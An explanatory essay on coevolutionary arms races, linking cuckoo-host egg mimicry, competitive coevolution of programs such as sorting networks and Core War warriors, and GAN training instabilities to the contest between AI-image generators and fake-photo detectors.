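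A cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so a first-time parent that learned from it would learn only the wrong thing. Suppose a pair breeds twice, with a 20% chance of parasitism each time, and learns from its first brood what its chicks look like. There is a 16% chance that the first brood is its own and the second is a cuckoo. Learning then lets the pair abandon the cuckoo and save weeks of work, but its own young in that nest are already dead. There is also a 16% chance that the cuckoo comes first, in which case the pair learns to recognize the cuckoo as its own and rejects a healthy brood the next time. The two sequences are equally likely at any parasitism rate, and the pair loses far more in the second than it gains in the first, so it does better never to learn.

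The argument also explains why chick rejection occurs mostly in host species whose own young grow up alongside the parasite. It does not rule out rejection in other hosts, since a host with an inborn rule would not risk mislearning. In 2003, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner reported that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon some lone cuckoo chicks.

Some hosts may also fail to recognise foreign chicks because their earlier defences succeed. According to Feeney (2014), theory predicts that defences at one stage of nesting affect how defences evolve at other stages. A host that throws out most foreign eggs rarely meets a foreign chick, so there is little selection for recognising one (the rare-enemy principle).

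Detector developers face a milder form of Lotem's problem. If some of the "genuine" training photos they collect from the web are AI-generated, the detector learns to accept images like those. A few mislabelled photos among many real ones do limited damage, as with the eggs, but a category in which most of the supposedly genuine photos were fake would be more like the case of the chick.

### Eggs that are hard to forge

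Hosts can also change what the parasite has to copy. The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler, lays white, blue, red or olive-green eggs with many kinds of markings. Each female lays the same type all her life, so her eggs carry a kind of signature. The cuckoo finch, a brood parasite whose chicks usually outcompete the host's young for food and starve them, lays eggs in a similar range of colours. But it does not choose nests that match its own eggs, so whether they match depends on chance.

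In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011) compared this defence with sharper recognition. On farmland near Choma in southern Zambia, they replaced one egg in each test nest with an egg from another nest of the same species. Prinias rejected 63 of 125 foreign eggs. Red-faced cisticolas, another host of the cuckoo finch, rejected 33 of 59.

Variable eggs protected prinias about as well as keen eyesight or stricter rules protected red-faced cisticolas. On a scale combining colour, brightness and pattern, two prinia eggs differed by 0.65 on average, compared with 0.38 for cisticola eggs. But prinias needed to see a difference of about 0.47 before they rejected an egg, compared with 0.28 for cisticolas. In a simulation based on these results, with real cuckoo finch eggs landing in random nests, prinias rejected 49% of the eggs and cisticolas 52%.

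Variety is most useful if it keeps changing, because a rare type loses its advantage as it spreads, as in matching-allele cycles. *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance* (2012), by the same two researchers, tests for such change in eggs from one area of Zambia. It compares a private collection, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, with eggs from 2007–2009. The study covers 432 prinia eggs and 88 cuckoo finch eggs, and uses a model of bird vision to measure their colours.

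After correction for sample size, the range of egg colours had grown to nearly four times its earlier volume in both prinias and cuckoo finches. Olive-green eggs had become much more common among prinias, while cuckoo finches had gone from laying mostly red eggs to mostly blue ones.

The researchers also ran a time-shift test on colour. Cuckoo finch eggs matched prinia eggs from their own period better than those from the other period, although the difference was small for the recent prinia eggs. Eggs from the same period matched more closely in the old sample than in the new one, so the prinias seem to have diversified faster than the cuckoo finches could follow. The cuckoo finches' copies of prinia markings improved in some respects and got worse in others.

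Spottiswoode and Stevens expect egg colours to cycle, because once parasites have followed hosts towards extreme colours, an average-looking egg should become safe again. But their two samples show only the move towards extreme colours, which would look the same at the start of a long escalation. They also had no parasite-free population for comparison, so something other than the parasite could have caused part of the change.

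Cuckoo finches still do not lay olive-green eggs, perhaps because of how they inherit their egg type. *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host–parasite coevolutionary arms race* (2022), by Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues, analysed DNA from 196 cuckoo finches in 141 nests of four host species. It found that females inherit their egg type from their mothers, as the geneticist Reginald Punnett had proposed for cuckoos in 1933. Finches that lay in prinia nests and those that lay in cisticola nests belong to two maternal lines that separated about 2.3 million years ago. The rest of their DNA is not divided this way, because females mate with males from any host's nest.

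The cuckoo finch's genes for egg colour probably lie on the W chromosome, which only female birds carry. A daughter inherits it from her mother almost unchanged, so a father raised by another host species cannot spoil her mimicry. But this also prevents new combinations. One maternal line that parasitises prinias lays blue or white eggs, and another lays red or white. An olive-green egg needs both the blue and the red pigment, and a finch cannot inherit one from each parent. Prinias apparently inherit egg colour from both parents, since egg type was unrelated to maternal line among 121 females.

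Spottiswoode and colleagues have not identified the genes, so the constraint is an inference, though Punnett did produce olive eggs by crossing chickens that laid blue and red ones. Cuckoo finch eggs also have simpler markings than prinia eggs. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* offers a second possible reason for this. The finch's closest relatives lay plain white eggs, so it may have started evolving patterns later than its host and still be behind, just as a host's defences can lag behind a parasite.

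Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, found that another host, the zitting cisticola, does better still. Its eggs fall into six distinct types, with few intermediates. In 90 egg-swapping trials, the birds rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 of the same type. They rejected one of their own eggs in only one trial. The researchers estimate that zitting cisticolas would accept about 15% of real cuckoo finch eggs, compared with 35% for prinias.

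When eggs fall into clear categories, hosts face less of a trade-off between accepting forgeries and rejecting their own eggs. If there are n equally common types and a host rejects every type except its own, it accepts a random forgery with probability 1/n, or about 17% with six types, and never rejects its own eggs. The comparison covers only four host species, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

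In this scheme, even if the parasite copies the whole range of host eggs perfectly, most of its eggs will still fail. A cisticola checks whether an egg could be its own, which rules out most eggs from its own species. A GAN's discriminator judges only whether an image could have come from the real collection, so a perfect copy defeats it. A shop that knew which marks a particular buyer's camera leaves on its photos would have a similar advantage over one that checked only whether a photo looked real. Some digital watermarks also rely on marks that are hard to forge.

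## Why do programs trained against each other go round in circles?

Races between programs are easier to study than races between birds, because a researcher can save every generation and rerun a race with one rule changed. Many of these races use an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidate programs, discards the worst, and builds the next generation by altering and combining the rest. Competitive coevolution uses two populations and scores each candidate on how it does against members of the other population.

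### Sorting networks and their parasites

*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes an experiment on sorting networks as the first practical success of this method. A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparators. Each comparator compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Designers try to use as few comparators as possible. For lists of 16 numbers, the best known design had 65 comparators in 1962, 63 in 1964, and 60 by the end of 1969.

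In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to match that record by simulated evolution. He started a population of 65,536 networks with the same 32 comparators, which most of the best known designs share. The computer scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly, and the better half reproduced. After up to 5,000 generations, the best working network had 65 comparators, no better than the design from 1962.

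Hillis found two reasons for this. The population soon settled on a few reasonable designs, which were hard to improve without first making them worse. The tests had also become too easy. After a few generations, almost every network sorted most of the sample lists, so the scores hardly distinguished better networks from worse ones.

He then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the opposing network failed to sort. When a flawed design became common, lists that exposed its flaw spread too, and other designs gained an advantage. The best network from these runs had 61 comparators, one more than the record.

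The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because some runs with parasites lasted tens of thousands of generations. But Hillis reports that runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred, so extra time alone would probably not have made up the difference.

Sorting networks also have an objective test, which most races lack. A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a 16-number network works.

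### What a win rate leaves out

Without an objective test, researchers have to rely on relative fitness, which is how well a candidate does against its current opponents. Its win rate can stay steady while it improves, declines or cycles, as with parasites that infect half their hosts year after year. A detector that catches half of all fakes every year may be much better than it used to be, or it may have gained some abilities and lost others.

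In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to tell these cases apart. Their method saves the best individual from every generation on both sides. After the run, each saved individual from one side plays the saved opponents from its own generation and every earlier one. A grid shows the results, with one cell for each contest, shaded by the margin of victory. The method resembles the biologists' time-shift test, but samples every generation.

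Steady improvement makes the shade change smoothly across the grid, while regular cycles produce diagonal bands.

Real plots are often harder to read. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) found 22 plots in published research. Eight showed progress and four showed none. The other ten were tartan-like patchworks of lines and rectangles, without regular bands. Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling.

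To check this, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 players for rock–paper–scissors. Each player consisted of three numbers, the probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors. When one population favoured rock, the other shifted towards paper, the first responded with scissors, and so on. A full cycle took about 40 generations. After they blurred out the noise, the plot showed clear diagonal bands. They found that irregular cycles produce a tartan pattern, but so does random drift, in which neither population is adapting to the other. A tartan plot alone therefore can't show that a race is cycling, so they recommend also recording which strategies the best players use in each generation.

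### Winning every step without getting anywhere

Rock–paper–scissors is intransitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, devised simple games to show what this does to a race. In one of them, a player is a pair of numbers, and higher is better for both. But when two players meet, only the number on which they are closest counts. Three players are enough to make a cycle:

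| Contest | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | What decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) against (4,5) | 3 | 1 | Second number: 6 beats 5 | (1,6) |
| (4,5) against (2,4) | 2 | 1 | Second number: 5 beats 4 | (4,5) |
| (2,4) against (1,6) | 1 | 2 | First number: 2 beats 1 | (2,4) |

A population that starts at (2,4) can move to (4,5), then to (1,6), and then back to (2,4), and each new version beats the one before. Only the first move is a real improvement. The move from (4,5) to (1,6) lowers the first number by three and raises the second by only one, but the loss doesn't count in the contest.

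Intransitivity does not always lead to cycles, however. *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, by Funes and Pujals, analyses about the simplest search possible, which makes a small random change to a player and keeps the new version if it beats the old one. The paper proves that in the long run the player moves in the average direction of all the changes that win. In the numbers game, this average points towards higher values of both numbers. If the changes fall evenly within a circle of radius 1, each successful one raises both numbers by about 0.12 on average, compared with 0.30 if the player with the higher total always won. Intransitivity therefore slows this search by more than half but does not stop it.

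If the winning changes exactly cancel out, the player wanders at random and the search makes no progress. Funes and Pujals found that neither a larger population nor requiring each new version to beat several past ones helps, but they expect this exact balance to be extremely rare. In other games, the winning changes lead on average towards players that lose to their own ancestors. This is worse than wandering, but choosing the best of many changes at each step can correct it.

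Races can also cycle because candidates specialise too narrowly in beating their current opponents. Suppose every current fake photo has badly drawn hands. A detector that checks only hands then does as well as one that also checks shadows, so nothing in training preserves the check on shadows. When a new generator draws hands properly but gets shadows wrong, the detector has to relearn to check shadows, and it may lose its ability to judge hands. A fraudster could then get past it with the old generator. Cartlidge traces three problems to relative fitness: over-specialisation, cycling, and disengagement, in which one side gets so far ahead that the race stalls.

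### A generator and a detector with one number each

Two programs can circle each other even without populations, as the generator and detector in a GAN sometimes do. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces GAN training to a case simple enough to solve by hand.

In their example, every genuine item is the number 0. The generator always produces the same number, t, so its fakes are perfect when t = 0. The detector multiplies whatever number it receives by its slope, s, and a higher result means that the item is more likely to be fake. Genuine items therefore always score 0, and fakes score s × t. Training adjusts s to raise the fakes' score and t to lower it. If the adjustments are infinitely small, then

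dt/dτ = −g·s

ds/dτ = g·t,

where τ is training time and g is a positive number that depends on the fakes' current score. To see where this leads, take the rate of change of t² + s²:

2t(−g·s) + 2s(g·t) = 0.

Since t² + s² never changes, the pair (t, s) moves round a circle and never reaches the centre, where the fakes are perfect and the detector gives everything the same score.

Suppose training starts with t = 1 and s = 0. The fakes are easy to tell from genuine items, so the detector's slope rises, which pushes t down towards 0. The slope is steepest when t reaches 0, where the fakes are perfect, so it pushes t on into negative numbers. The detector is now wrong, because it scores the fakes below genuine items. Its slope falls and turns negative, which pushes t back up, and the same thing happens from the other side. The generator makes perfect fakes twice on every lap, and in two of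 the circle's four quarters the detector ranks fakes as more genuine than genuine items.

The path is an exact circle only if the adjustments are infinitely small. With g at 1 and a step size of 0.1, two programs that update at the same time end each lap about 37% further from the centre. If they take turns, they keep circling at roughly the same distance.

A small change to the training makes them settle. Mescheder and colleagues add a penalty for a steep slope, so that the detector's equation becomes

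ds/dτ = g·t − γ·s,

where γ is the strength of the penalty. The rate of change of t² + s² is now −2γs², which is negative unless the slope is zero. The circle therefore turns into an inward spiral. With g = 1 and γ = 0.2, the distance from the centre roughly halves on each lap, and at γ = 2 the circling stops altogether.

For real GANs, which have millions of weights, the proof covers only training that starts close to the solution. Other researchers had earlier proved that GANs converge without a penalty, but only if real and generated data vary smoothly in every direction. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, so they may not meet that condition. In practice, the penalty let Mescheder and colleagues train stable generators for all 1,000 categories of a large image collection, and for faces at a resolution of 1024 × 1024. Without it, the generators soon produced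 only a few kinds of image.

The penalty suits a developer who controls both programs and wants a good generator. It makes the detector respond less sharply to small differences, and when it works perfectly, the detector ends up guessing. Anyone who relies on a detector to catch fraud would want it to pick up those differences, so this way of ending the cycle is not much use outside the laboratory.

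### Training against past opponents

The operator of a detector can instead keep old opponents and continue to train the detector against them. An early example is Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's hall of fame, from 1997. It saves the best individual from each generation, and new candidates compete against a sample of these as well as their current opponents.

For example, suppose the population in the numbers game has moved from (2,4) to (4,5), and (2,4) is in the archive. The next step in the cycle would be (1,6), which beats (4,5) but loses to (2,4). A player such as (5,7) beats both, so it gets a higher score than (1,6) and the cycle ends.

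Testing against an archive of past champions takes more contests as the archive grows. If 100 candidates in each generation play every past champion, a run of 1,000 generations takes about 50 million contests, compared with 100,000 if they play only the latest champion. Playing a random sample takes fewer contests but may leave out the opponent that would have exposed a weakness. Each new opponent also has less influence on the score. With 20 equally weighted opponents, a detector that beats every generator except the newest still scores 95%, even though the newest may matter most.

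Competitive fitness sharing, another of Rosin and Belew's ideas, gives more weight to opponents that few candidates can beat. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the candidates that beat it. Suppose nine of ten detectors catch the fakes from all five familiar generators, while the tenth catches only those from a sixth generator, which the other nine miss. Each of the nine earns 5 × 1/9 = 0.56 points, and the tenth earns a full point. This scoring keeps rare abilities in the population until other candidates can combine them with more common ones.

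Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, studied this method in a game between "hosts" and "parasites", each a string of 100 zeros and ones. Hosts won by matching enough of a parasite's digits, and parasites won by avoiding a match. Without sharing, the hosts gained more ones, the parasites moved towards zeros, the hosts followed them, and the race went in cycles. Sharing keeps a wider range of strategies in play, so exploiting one opponent's habits brings less benefit. But they also found that the populations could settle into a stable set of specialists, none of which did well in general.

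Pareto methods compare results separately instead of combining them into a single score. In *Pareto coevolution*, Noble and Watson (2001) treat performance against each opponent as a separate dimension. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Suppose detector A catches 90% of one generator's fakes and 20% of another's, detector B catches 50% of each, and detector C catches 45% and 40%. B dominates C, so C can be discarded. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both stay, even though A has the higher average.

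The same principle can keep an archive small. An old opponent is worth storing only if it reveals a difference between candidates that the other stored opponents don't. But the more opponents there are, the less often one candidate dominates another. If results against different opponents were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other would be one in two with two opponents, but only about one in 500 with ten. Nearly every candidate would then survive, and selection would have little effect.

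All these methods aim at progress. Thomas Miconi, who studies artificial evolution, distinguishes three kinds: local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against past ones, and global progress means doing better against all possible ones. A race that cycles makes local progress at every step. An archive encourages historical progress, but historical progress does not guarantee global progress. In one experiment that Miconi discusses, individuals evolved with a hall of fame lost to individuals evolved without one.

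Plots of a program's results against ancestral opponents have the same limitation. If the program trained against those ancestors, beating them again is little evidence that it can beat opponents it hasn't seen.

### Programs that a language model evolves

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an archive on a more complicated contest, Core War. In this programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns running one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its opponent's code, and the last program running wins. Some warriors copy themselves throughout the memory, some scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them, and some scan for the enemy before they attack.

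A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and changes existing ones. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm searches for a warrior that does well in a battle against the champions of earlier rounds. To preserve variety, the algorithm sorts warriors by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and each warrior competes for a place only with others like it. The best warrior becomes the new champion.

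The researchers first ran a single round of training against each of 294 warriors written by people. Between them, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 283 of these. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only about 28%, so most had specialised in the opponent they had trained against.

They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors, and varied how many past champions a new warrior had to face. They measured a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied with. Generality rose over the rounds whether new warriors faced ten past champions or only the latest one. Facing a series of different opponents therefore seems to reduce over-specialisation, even without a long archive of past champions.

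Training against a longer history of opponents reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted every set of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. They found 77% fewer of these cycles with a history of ten opponents than with a history of one. A drop was to be expected, because a champion that beats all its predecessors cannot form a cycle with any two of them. The rise in generality is stronger evidence of progress, because it was measured against opponents outside the lineage and so is closer to what Miconi means by global progress.

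Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, although their code remained just as varied. Core War therefore seems to have some strategies that work against most opponents. Training against an archive of past opponents can find such a strategy only if one exists. Rock–paper–scissors has none, so the best a player can do is choose at random.

Each new warrior in the experiment adapted to its predecessors, which never changed, so the race was one-sided. As the history grew, each new champion made up a smaller share of it, so the set of opponents changed less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues attribute some of the slowdown in later rounds to this. A developer who trains a detector on a growing collection of old fakes has the same advantage, because stored fakes do not change either. That should protect the detector against the return of old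 generators, but not necessarily against a new one designed to evade it.

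## Why does a race stall when one side gets far ahead?

An archive of past opponents can keep a race from going in circles, but a race can also stall. In disengagement, one side wins nearly every contest, so selection no longer favors better variants over worse ones.

The simplest game that shows this is a one-number version of Watson and Pollack's numbers game. Each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. Take four "hosts" and let them play two different sets of four "parasites":

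| Host | Win rate against parasites with 47, 49, 51 and 53 ones | Win rate against parasites with 60, 62, 64 and 66 ones |
|---|---|---|
| 52 ones | 75% | 0% |
| 50 ones | 50% | 0% |
| 48 ones | 25% | 0% |
| 46 ones | 0% | 0% |

Better hosts win more often against the first set of parasites, so they leave more offspring. The parasites in the second set win every time, so the worst host is as likely to reproduce as the best, and selection among the parasites stops too.

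*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) measures disengagement by the gap between the two sides' average scores. In the example, the gap is 0.25 with the first set of parasites and 1, the maximum, with the second.

Once selection stops, both populations drift, because mutation continues and nothing removes the harmful changes. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge show this with two populations of 25 that started with no ones. Each mutation wrote a one 75% of the time in parasites and 25% of the time in hosts. Both sides climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150. Then every parasite pulled ahead of every host, and selection stopped. The parasites drifted to 75 ones and the hosts fell back to 25, the levels that mutation alone produces. In a run where mutation wrote ones and zeros equally often on both sides, selection continued and both populations reached 100, so the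 stall left even the winning parasites well short of what selection could have achieved.

A race can stall before one side is completely ahead. Cartlidge distinguishes full disengagement, in which no choice of current opponents would reveal a difference between competitors on the same side, from a weaker kind that depends on which opponents happen to be drawn. Suppose the best host can beat 20% of the parasites but plays only five, chosen at random. The chance that it can beat none of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and it then scores zero like every other host. With 20 opponents, the chance falls to about 1%.

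### How one side breaks away

A race stalls mainly because one side can improve more easily than the other. In a race to evolve sorting networks, for example, it is much easier at the start to find a list that is hard to sort than to find a network that sorts well. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) calls this stall "detachment" and lists two common triggers, a difference in the speed of evolution and a loss of differences in score.

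Ordinary selection makes the problem worse. When parasites win most contests, only the few that sometimes lose reveal which hosts are better. But these have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring, and each generation contains fewer opponents that the hosts can learn from.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), tested how much asymmetry stalls a race. They gave each of 25 hosts one string of 100 digits and each of 25 parasites two strings. A parasite's position counted as a one if either string had a one there. With random digits, a host has 50 ones on average and a parasite has 75. In a typical run, the two sides were disengaged from about generation 75 to 450 and fell back to those averages. With three strings, which give a random parasite 87.5 ones on average, the parasites pulled ahead immediately and the hosts never caught up.

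In later experiments, they gave both sides one string and made the parasites' mutations favour ones, while the hosts' mutations produced ones and zeros equally often. With a parasite bias of 75%, a typical run disengaged between generations 150 and 175 and again between 250 and 500. With a bias of 90%, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and stayed disengaged. Larger populations and more opponents per player made disengagement less likely but did not rule it out.

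### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, changes what the parasites gain by winning. The name comes from biology, where a parasite that disables its host too quickly may have less chance to spread. Let x be a parasite's number of wins divided by the number won by the best parasite of its generation, and let v be the virulence, between 0.5 and 1. The parasite's reward is

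f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v².

The same formula can be written as 1 − (1 − x/v)², which shows that the reward peaks at 1 when x = v. If the best parasite wins every contest, x is simply the share of contests won, and the rewards are:

| Share of contests won | v = 1 | v = 0.75 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

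At v = 1, more wins always bring a higher reward, as in an ordinary race. At v = 0.75, a parasite that wins 75% of its contests earns 1, while one that wins all of them or only half earns 0.89. Parasites that sometimes lose therefore spread through the population, and their losses show which hosts are better.

With v = 0.75 from the start, typical runs stayed engaged throughout, even at a parasite bias of 90%. Both sides ended up with more ones than drift would have produced. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with a bias of 75% and lowered v at generation 250, they prevented its second stall.

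Lowering v after a stall has begun has no effect. If every parasite wins every contest, every x is 1 and all the rewards are equal, whatever the value of v. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting populations in a disengaged state, with 30 runs at each of three virulence levels. The populations took the same time to first re-engage at all three levels, because re-engagement depended only on chance mutations. An archive might help the losing side, since some hosts may beat parasites from many generations ago. It would not help the winning side in this game, because parasites that beat every current host would usually beat the hosts' weaker ancestors too.

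Reduced virulence has a drawback even when it prevents a stall, because it rewards parasites for being imperfect opponents. To measure this drawback, Cartlidge made a single population play against itself, which kept the race from stalling. After 600 generations, its members averaged 99.1 ones at v = 1, 94.8 at v = 0.75 and 75.1 at v = 0.5. Virulence should therefore be as high as possible without stalling the race, but that level is hard to know in advance and may change during a run.

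The method also helped with a more practical problem, evolving sorting networks of 45 comparators for lists of 13 numbers. Cartlidge ran each condition 30 times. When hosts met parasites from anywhere in the population, reduced virulence produced better networks than ordinary coevolution, especially in small populations. Ordinary coevolution did no better than testing the networks on random lists until each population had 100 members. This pattern fits disengagement as the explanation, since small populations disengage more easily, and Cartlidge saw long stalls in individual runs. But sorting networks are complicated, so other causes could have contributed, and Cartlidge calls the results suggestive, not conclusive.

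### Adjusting virulence during a race

Cartlidge first tried to adjust v automatically by counting how many different scores the players achieved. With five opponents and half a point for a draw, 11 scores are possible. If 8 of them occur, engagement is (8 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.7, and one version of the rule sets v to 0.7. When fewer scores occur, v falls, though never below 0.5. In the counting game, this version nearly eliminated disengagement. When the population played against itself, this version reached 99.2 ones, about the same as ordinary selection. On sorting networks, it did no better than a fixed low v.

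In 2011, Cartlidge and Djamel Ait-Boudaoud published a rule that uses the parasites' average score, X, instead. With the settings they recommend, the change in v each generation is

0.3 × (the previous change) + 0.00875 × (0.56 − X).

Virulence falls when the parasites' average score is above 0.56 and rises when it is below. If the average stayed at 0.90, virulence would soon fall by about 0.004 per generation and would take roughly 60 generations to go from 1 to 0.75. A strongly favoured side can get far ahead sooner than that, so the rule changes virulence by larger amounts in the first few generations.

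Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge later tried a method that changes both populations. When the gap between the sides grows, it replaces some of the leading side's best players with its worst, and some of the trailing side's worst with its best. They compared it with the 2011 rule at 50 combinations of mutation bias, with 50 runs at each. The new method kept every run engaged at 38 combinations, and the older rule did so at 12. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the runs lasted 1,000 generations and covered biases for which nobody had tuned the older rule.

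Better engagement did not produce better players, however. Both rules produced a perfect host about equally often, and when the bias was very uneven, hosts came closer to perfection under the older rule. Both rules failed at the most extreme settings. In one pair of runs, mutations always wrote a one in parasites but only 20% of the time in hosts, and the race stalled at about generation 410 under the older rule and 550 under the new one.

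According to *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014), Ashlock and colleagues tried rewarding parasites directly for producing a wide range of scores among the hosts, but this did not work. Parasites that produce very varied scores are usually not much of a challenge, so hosts learn little by beating them.

### Even contests without progress

Win rates can also look normal when neither side is improving. In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described "mediocre stable states", in which both sides settle into a limited set of strategies and stop improving.

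Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess programs that take turns playing white. If every program deliberately loses as black, each wins half its games without being any good at chess. A program that started trying to win as black would do better, but only if it could beat an opponent that was trying to win as white. Something similar happened in the First World War, when British and German troops on parts of the Western Front fired their artillery at the same time each day and did not fire at mealtimes. Their commanders ended the arrangement by rotating troops and ordering raids.

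A shop and a fraudster have no such common interest, because every fake that passes costs the shop money. A company that makes both a detector and the fakes used to test it is more like the chess programs, because easy fakes make its detector look good. The company may not notice the problem until customers start using the detector.

A mediocre state can also arise without cooperation. Suppose some programs predict coin tosses and others produce them. If half the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails, they are right 50% of the time on average, the same as random guessers. But an opponent that always produces tails beats every predictor that guesses heads.

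Fitness sharing led to a similar state in Cartlidge and Bullock's matching game and left the hosts divided into two groups of specialists. When they used reduced virulence instead, with v = 0.5, the hosts became generalists that could beat some parasites of either kind. When they combined the two methods, the hosts first split into specialists and then became generalists.

Sharing encourages players to differ from one another, whereas reduced virulence keeps their scores different. A varied population is still disengaged if all its members lose to every opponent, because their scores are then the same. Likewise, a company could build ten detectors that work in very different ways and have no basis for choosing between them if a new generator defeats all ten.

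Ficici and Pollack's remedy used a third population. A test earned a high reward if a "friendly" population could solve it and a "hostile" one could not. This discouraged tests that were trivial or impossible for everyone.

### When a GAN's discriminator gets too good

A GAN can stall in a similar way, even though its networks learn by small adjustments to their weights instead of by selection. The generator improves by following the gradient, which measures how a small change in each of its weights would affect the discriminator's score. If the discriminator scores an image as almost certainly fake, and small changes to the generator's weights barely alter that score, the gradient is close to zero and the generator barely improves.

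*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why discriminators so easily become this good. Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. The image consists of 12,288 values, but the generator's possible outputs form a sheet of at most 100 dimensions in the space of all such images. Real photographs also seem to occupy a very thin part of that space. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any sizeable area, much as two wires bent at random might touch at a point but would not run along each other. A discriminator can therefore tell real images from generated ones almost perfectly, even if the two sheets are very close together.

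Researchers trained image generators for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, then froze each one and trained a new discriminator from scratch to tell its images from real ones. The new discriminators reached perfect accuracy, in some cases after fewer than 50 training steps, even when the generated images were remarkably good.

Arjovsky and Bottou also proved a limit on what the generator can learn from such a discriminator. If the discriminator is within ε of a perfect one, the generator's gradient is smaller than

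M × ε / (1 − ε),

where M depends on how strongly the generator's images respond to changes in its weights. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.11M, and at ε = 0.001 it is about 0.001M. The better the discriminator, the less the generator can learn from it.

One standard fix is to change the generator's objective. In the original version, it tries to lower the discriminator's confidence that its images are fake. In the modified version, which Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed, it tries to raise the discriminator's confidence that they are real. These sound the same, but they give very different gradients when the generator is losing. The table shows the size of the push on the discriminator's raw output, before the network converts that output into a probability:

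| Probability the discriminator gives that a fake is real | Push under the original objective | Push under the modified objective |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The modified objective gives a losing generator large updates, but not necessarily useful ones. Arjovsky and Bottou found that updates still got worse as the discriminator improved, and that training became very unstable. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey of such methods, reports that the change reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Another review, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), reports that the modified objective can lead the generator to produce only a few kinds of image.

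A developer can also add random noise to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. The noise thickens the two sheets until they overlap, so the discriminator can no longer separate them perfectly. Like reduced virulence, this handicaps the stronger side so that the weaker side can still learn from the contest. But the results depend heavily on the kind of noise.

A third fix is to measure the distance between fakes and real data differently. In the one-number example, every genuine item is 0 and every fake is t. The original GAN's measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is log 2, or about 0.69, whether t is 5 or 0.01. It falls to zero only when t is exactly 0, so it does not change as the fakes get closer to the real items. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the fakes would have to move to match the real items, so it is 5 in the first case and 0.01 in the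 second, and a generator can use it to tell whether a change brings the fakes closer.

### Do deployed detectors stall in the same way?

The hosts in the counting game learn only from whether they win. Most detectors get more information than that, because developers train them on labelled fakes. If a detector rates 1,000 fakes from a new generator as genuine, it has lost every contest, but each label still indicates how to adjust it. Under the standard training objective, the largest corrections come from the fakes it most confidently rates as genuine.

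A detector that has been completely defeated can still learn as long as someone supplies labelled examples. Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminators began with no ability to recognise fakes and quickly became perfect because the researchers knew which images were generated. The DIRE detector similarly recovered after retraining.

A generator whose output is always detected can usually keep improving too, because language models and diffusion models learn from real examples, not from a detector. Even if a detector caught every image from the best current model, the developer could still train a more realistic one.

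Disengagement can therefore happen only when a learner's sole feedback comes from the contest. Most detectors and generators are trained separately, which protects them from disengagement, but some of the people who use them learn only from the contest.

Suppose, for example, that a fraudster can't see a shop's detector and each AI picture has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. If the fraudster submits 20, there is a 98% chance that all of them fail. If the shop reports only that each picture failed, the fraudster can't tell which came closest. If it also shows scores, the fraudster can see that a picture rated 0.93 came closer than one rated 0.99, and work from that one. A shop that is well ahead therefore has a reason to keep its scores and any list of faults private. This won't stop a fraudster who practises on a similar public detector or waits for a better generator.

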